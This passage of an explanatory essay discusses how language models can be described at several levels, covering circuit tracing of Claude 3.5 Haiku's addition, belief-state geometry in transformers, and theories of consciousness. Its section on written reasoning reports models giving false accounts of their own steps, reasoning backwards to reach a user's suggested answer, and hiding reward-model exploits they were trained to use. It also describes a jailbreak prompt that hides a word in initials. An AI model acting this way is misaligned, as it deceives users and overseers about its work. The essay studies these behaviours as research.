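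The looser definitions, which let each high-level variable depend on the whole detailed state, can still cover temperature and pressure. The fit is only approximate, because a few very unusual arrangements of molecules would behave differently from others with the same temperature and pressure.

Some intentional descriptions also match the mechanism. Suppose an observer says that a chess program took a queen because it believed the queen was undefended. If the program stores whether each piece has a defender, a tester can replace the queen's entry with one from a game in which the queen had a defender. If the program then plays as it would if the queen were defended, and similar swaps work in other positions, the belief corresponds to part of the mechanism.

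Newell recognised that many of the beliefs observers attribute to a chess program have no corresponding part in the program. A description of the program's knowledge may therefore predict its moves very well without being a constructive abstraction of it.

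## Language models described at several levels

The developers of a large language model choose its training task, but they don't write the procedures it uses to do that task. Those form during training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does the task well. The developers therefore don't start with a correct account of how the model works, as programmers do when they write a chess program's search procedure. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue that cognitive scientists have suitable tools for explaining such models, because they have spent decades studying minds they didn't build. They sort these tools by Marr's three levels: the task, the procedure and the physical parts, which for a language model are its artificial neurons and the weights that connect them.

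### What the training task predicts

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text. Thomas McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted in 2024 that models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where its frequency should make no difference. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time for lists of 30 letters, but 17% for lists of 29. It also decoded messages in a simple cipher, and got 51% right when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

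A model could miscount a list because one number is more common in text than another. Suppose its count is unreliable, so that its evidence favours the true number over its neighbour by only 3 to 1, and 30 appears in text four times as often as 29. If the list has 30 letters, the combined odds are 12 to 1 in favour of 30. If the list has 29 letters, the odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of 30, so the model gives the wrong answer.

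The prediction requires no knowledge of GPT-4's weights, but it does not show how GPT-4 counts. The percentages are for a 2023 model and do not indicate how well 2026 models count. After training a model to predict text, developers also train it further, for example to follow instructions, so text prediction is only part of what shapes it.

Researchers can also compare a model with a rational standard, such as the rule that the probabilities of rain and of no rain should add up to 1. When asked for pairs of related probabilities like these, GPT-4 broke the rules of probability systematically, much as people do. Ku and colleagues warn that such a failure may come from the wording of the question rather than a lack of ability.

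### What behaviour shows about the procedure

Psychologists learned a good deal about human vision from people's mistakes. People can easily find a red shape among green ones, however many there are. Finding a red square among red circles and green squares gets harder as their number grows, because no single feature distinguishes it. Researchers gave both kinds of task to vision-language models, which are language models with an added system for reading images. The models did well on the first kind but worse on the second as the number of distracting shapes increased. When they described several objects at once, they sometimes attributed the colour of one to the shape of another, and did so more often when the objects' features were easier to confuse.

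Ku and colleagues infer that these models represent features such as colour and shape separately and process many objects at once. A system that examined one object at a time would be less likely to mix up the colours and shapes of different objects. The inference is indirect, since another procedure might produce the same errors, but it can be made even when a model's weights are secret.

Similarity judgements are harder to interpret. When researchers asked GPT-3 to rate how similar pairs of musical notes were, its ratings fell as the notes moved further apart but rose again at an octave, as people's ratings do. GPT-3 was trained only on text and could have learned this pattern from what people write about music. The match therefore shows that the model has information about pitch, but not that it uses this information as a listener would.

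### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

With access to the weights, researchers can look for the procedure directly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. They first rewrote the model's activity in terms of features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. To find out what the features for addition responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer, and found two paths running side by side:

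- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into one for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds into one for "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 would give the same result. This method doesn't require carrying a 1, since the estimate determines the tens.

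The feature for 6 + 9 also becomes active in text that contains no sum. In one case, the model had to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year of publication, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed as the account predicts, which is good evidence that the feature supplies it.

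The researchers also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the features that produced its answer were the same as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain from text in which people describe the method taught in schools, while its ability to add developed because training strengthened whatever produced the right numbers.

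The model's reply is a correct method for adding 36 and 59 but a false description of what the model did. The two methods can also fail differently. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85. A bad estimate could give 85 or 105, and it could also spoil 32 + 53, which involves no carrying. Each description of the case has its own use:

| Description | What it attributes to the model | What it is good for |
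|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding the sum of 36 and 59 | Checking the answer |
| Procedure | Estimating the size, looking up the last digit, and combining them | Predicting mistakes and where else the same steps will appear |
| Weights and activations | Particular features that strengthen or weaken others | Changing the answer by intervening |
| The model's own account | Adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens | Showing a person how to check the sum |

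As Ku and colleagues note, the second and third rows are hard to separate for neural networks, because the researchers discovered the procedure by studying the activations. The tracing method also doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on, and on many prompts it gives no satisfactory account. The result covers one older model. Sutter and colleagues failed to find a carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary rotations, which is compatible with that model using a similar procedure but doesn't establish that it does.

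### Belief states in the shape of the activations

The Anthropic researchers started from the activations and worked out what they meant, while another line of research starts from theory and predicts what the activations should look like. If a source of text has hidden states, the best predictor must track how probable each one is, given the text so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers do this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer receives, adds to and passes on.

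Shai and colleagues' first source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens. A belief about which state the source is in is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and the centre for equal probability across all three. The beliefs that a Bayesian observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the tokens without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal.

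Several controls tested whether the fit was flexible enough to produce a fractal from anything. The pattern still appeared when the map was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When the beliefs were shuffled so that each input had the wrong one, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually as the network learned.

Even so, the fractal can't show that the network tracks anything more than next-token probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for Mess3, a linear map can convert those probabilities into the beliefs and vice versa.

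For a second source in the 2024 experiments, different beliefs about the source's state can give the same next-token prediction. The source emits two random digits, each 0 or 1, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows where a round begins and has seen only its first digit considers 0 and 1 equally likely for the second, whatever the first was, but she must remember the first to predict the third. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of different beliefs. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measured distances, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The network had therefore kept information that it would need only for later predictions.

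Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all the layers to find this second pattern, since no single layer contained it. The two sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. They also didn't intervene on the beliefs, so they couldn't show that the network used them or updated them by Bayes' rule. A 2025 follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, interprets attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, as building up the pattern within the space of beliefs.

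### Many hidden variables at once

The space of beliefs grows very quickly with the number of parts in a source. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combines five small sources into one stream of tokens, which don't show which part came from which source. Each source has three latent dimensions, so a joint belief about all five varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or 10 in total, and lose no information if the sources are independent given the tokens.

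During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's activations fell to about 10. A joint representation would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so lack of room doesn't explain the outcome. When the sources were not quite independent, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, which made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later. This order resembles Rosas's rule for reinforcement learning, which is to start with a coarse description and refine it as learning proceeds.

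Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to two agents that respond to each other's actions. If one agent has three hidden states and the other has two hidden states and three possible actions, a joint belief varies in $3 \times 2 \times 3 - 1 = 17$ dimensions, but separate beliefs need only $2 + 5 = 7$. A transformer trained on one such pair's behaviour represented the beliefs about each agent in a separate set of dimensions, with a linear fit of $R^2 \geq 0.992$ (1 is perfect). When the researchers inserted a different belief about one agent, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what that belief implied. Interventions didn't work this well for every pair tested.

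They also prove that any process with two streams of data can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. Being able to describe a process this way is therefore no evidence that it contains two agents, just as an intentional description that fits any deterministic system is no evidence of beliefs. The experiment provides evidence that the network itself uses the division into two agents. The advantage of this division can disappear if an observer coarse-grains the behaviour, because merging actions may destroy the information that keeps the two beliefs separate.

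### From toy sources to language models

All these networks learned only from artificial data. Balcells and colleagues tested six openly available language models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q...") generated by sources with hidden states, and let it infer the pattern as it processed them. They designed 30 of the 40 sources themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

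After enough letters, a linear map could recover the correct beliefs from the activations. The best $R^2$ for each combination of model and source was between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one, and the models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting an unrelated belief didn't produce this shift.

The high $R^2$ values overstate how much the models track. Maps fitted to activations from sequences with only short-range patterns also had surprisingly high values for most kinds of source, so the relevant evidence is the difference between the two sets of values. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a program that remembers only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also chose sources that the models could predict well. They haven't established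 whether the part of a belief that doesn't affect the next letter influences later predictions.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to get closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally moved to a neighbour. He then trained a smaller model on the text and compared the smaller model's activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

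The fit was much weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from detecting the current direction in the recent text, and only the remaining 0.08 can be attributed to having learned the order of the ring. A different measurement gave clearer evidence of that order. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true one best fitted the model's average activations for the eight directions, but it did not stand out in the control model.

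These belief states resemble the ones in Biehl and Virgo's test, and here researchers can also locate them in the network and change them. But these beliefs, about which of three states a letter generator is in, are much simpler than the beliefs people attribute to a chatbot. No one can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English. Shai and colleagues expect a full belief about them to have more dimensions than a model's residual stream, so any real model would have to compress it.

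### Written reasoning as a description

A language model can also describe its own reasoning. Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, but many models write out their steps first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Anthropic asks whether such text gives the steps the model took or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

Steps written before the answer are more likely to be accurate than steps written after it, because the model can read and use them as it continues. Ku and colleagues report that language models choose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they reason in writing, but erratically when they don't, sometimes ignoring the probabilities altogether.

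Sometimes the text contains something that the activations don't. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked how to make one. They found features for producing the separate letters, but none that combined them into the word. The model assembled the word only by writing it, and began to refuse a sentence later.

But text can influence an answer and still misdescribe where its steps came from. The researchers compared three pieces of written reasoning by the same model:

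| Task | What the model wrote | What the activations showed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | It worked from the square root of 64 | It did calculate the square root of 64 |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | It had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation, and it had no calculator |
| Find the same cosine and multiply by 5, after the user has suggested that the result is 4 | The cosine is 0.8 | It had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would give the user's answer |

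In the last case, weakening the features for the user's 4 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model kept getting 8 as the root of 64 whatever the user suggested. The second case is less certain, because the tracing method might have missed a calculation.

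The third case also shows a limit of testing written reasoning by editing a step and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well go on to write 3, and it would pass the test because its conclusion depends on the written cosine. But the test wouldn't reveal that the model had derived the original cosine from the conclusion. Discovering that requires changing the user's suggestion or looking inside the model.

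Training can also teach a model to leave things out. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores answers during training, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem. They also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws, so it did not disclose them when asked. Features related to the flaws were nevertheless active in nearly every conversation. Suppressing them cut the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

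An observer could describe this model as wanting to please the scoring program, and for the poems this description matches the mechanism fairly well. The description also predicts the model's habit of recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, which the scoring program supposedly scored highly, but it explains this habit less well. Features for recipes in general contributed most to the model's choice of "chocolate", which suggests that training had built in the habit directly.

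Psychologists have long had reasons not to rely only on self-reports, and some of their indirect methods also work on language models. GPT-4 advised against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor at management, but when asked to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often assigned "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "management" and "salary" to Ben.

Written reasoning is still useful. It is easy to read, it can be part of the computation, and it was accurate in the square-root problem. It is weakest as evidence when the model has a reason to reach a particular answer or when training has penalised it for disclosing something, which are often the cases where an accurate account matters most. Its reliability may also change between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less dependable.

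### When the verdict depends on the level

An engineer can choose a different level of description for each question, but someone who asks whether a language model is conscious may not have that freedom, because according to many theories consciousness depends on one particular level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) extends Marr's scheme to five levels and sorts theories of consciousness by which level is critical in each. The levels are a system's behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of its physical parts, its organisation as a living organism, and the organism together with its environment.

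Each level is meant to be a coarse-graining of the next. Two computers with different hardware can run the same program, in which case they perform the same computations but differ in their physical causal structure. A theory on which consciousness depends only on computation implies that either both are conscious or neither is, while a theory based on causal structure could imply that only one is. Theories that require a particular material, such as living cells, add restrictions that can apply at several levels.

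Chandaria and colleagues combine the evidence about a system with a person's confidence in each kind of theory. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose two people agree on how likely a language model is to have what each level would require, but disagree about which level is critical:

| Level | Chance that the model has what is required | First person's confidence that this level is critical | Second person's confidence |
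|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Computation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Causal structure | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Organism | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Organism and environment | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Multiplying along each row and adding the products gives the first person a probability of about 0.49 that the model is conscious and the second about 0.04, although they agree on every fact about the model.

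With their full method, Chandaria and colleagues get results for current language models from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which level a person favours and how she reads the evidence. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the method is to its assumptions, not how likely the models are to be conscious. The method gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat, but almost every theory gives the same answer for those two, so they are a weak test of how it handles a disputed case.

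The method also assumes a discoverable relation between how a system is organised and what it experiences. Even someone who accepts this needs a reason to favour one level of description, and the tests that researchers use on language models don't provide one. For example, an intervention can show that a network represents a belief about its input and uses it to predict the next word. The first person in the table would count that as relevant evidence of consciousness, but the second could fully accept the result and hardly change her mind about whether the network is conscious.
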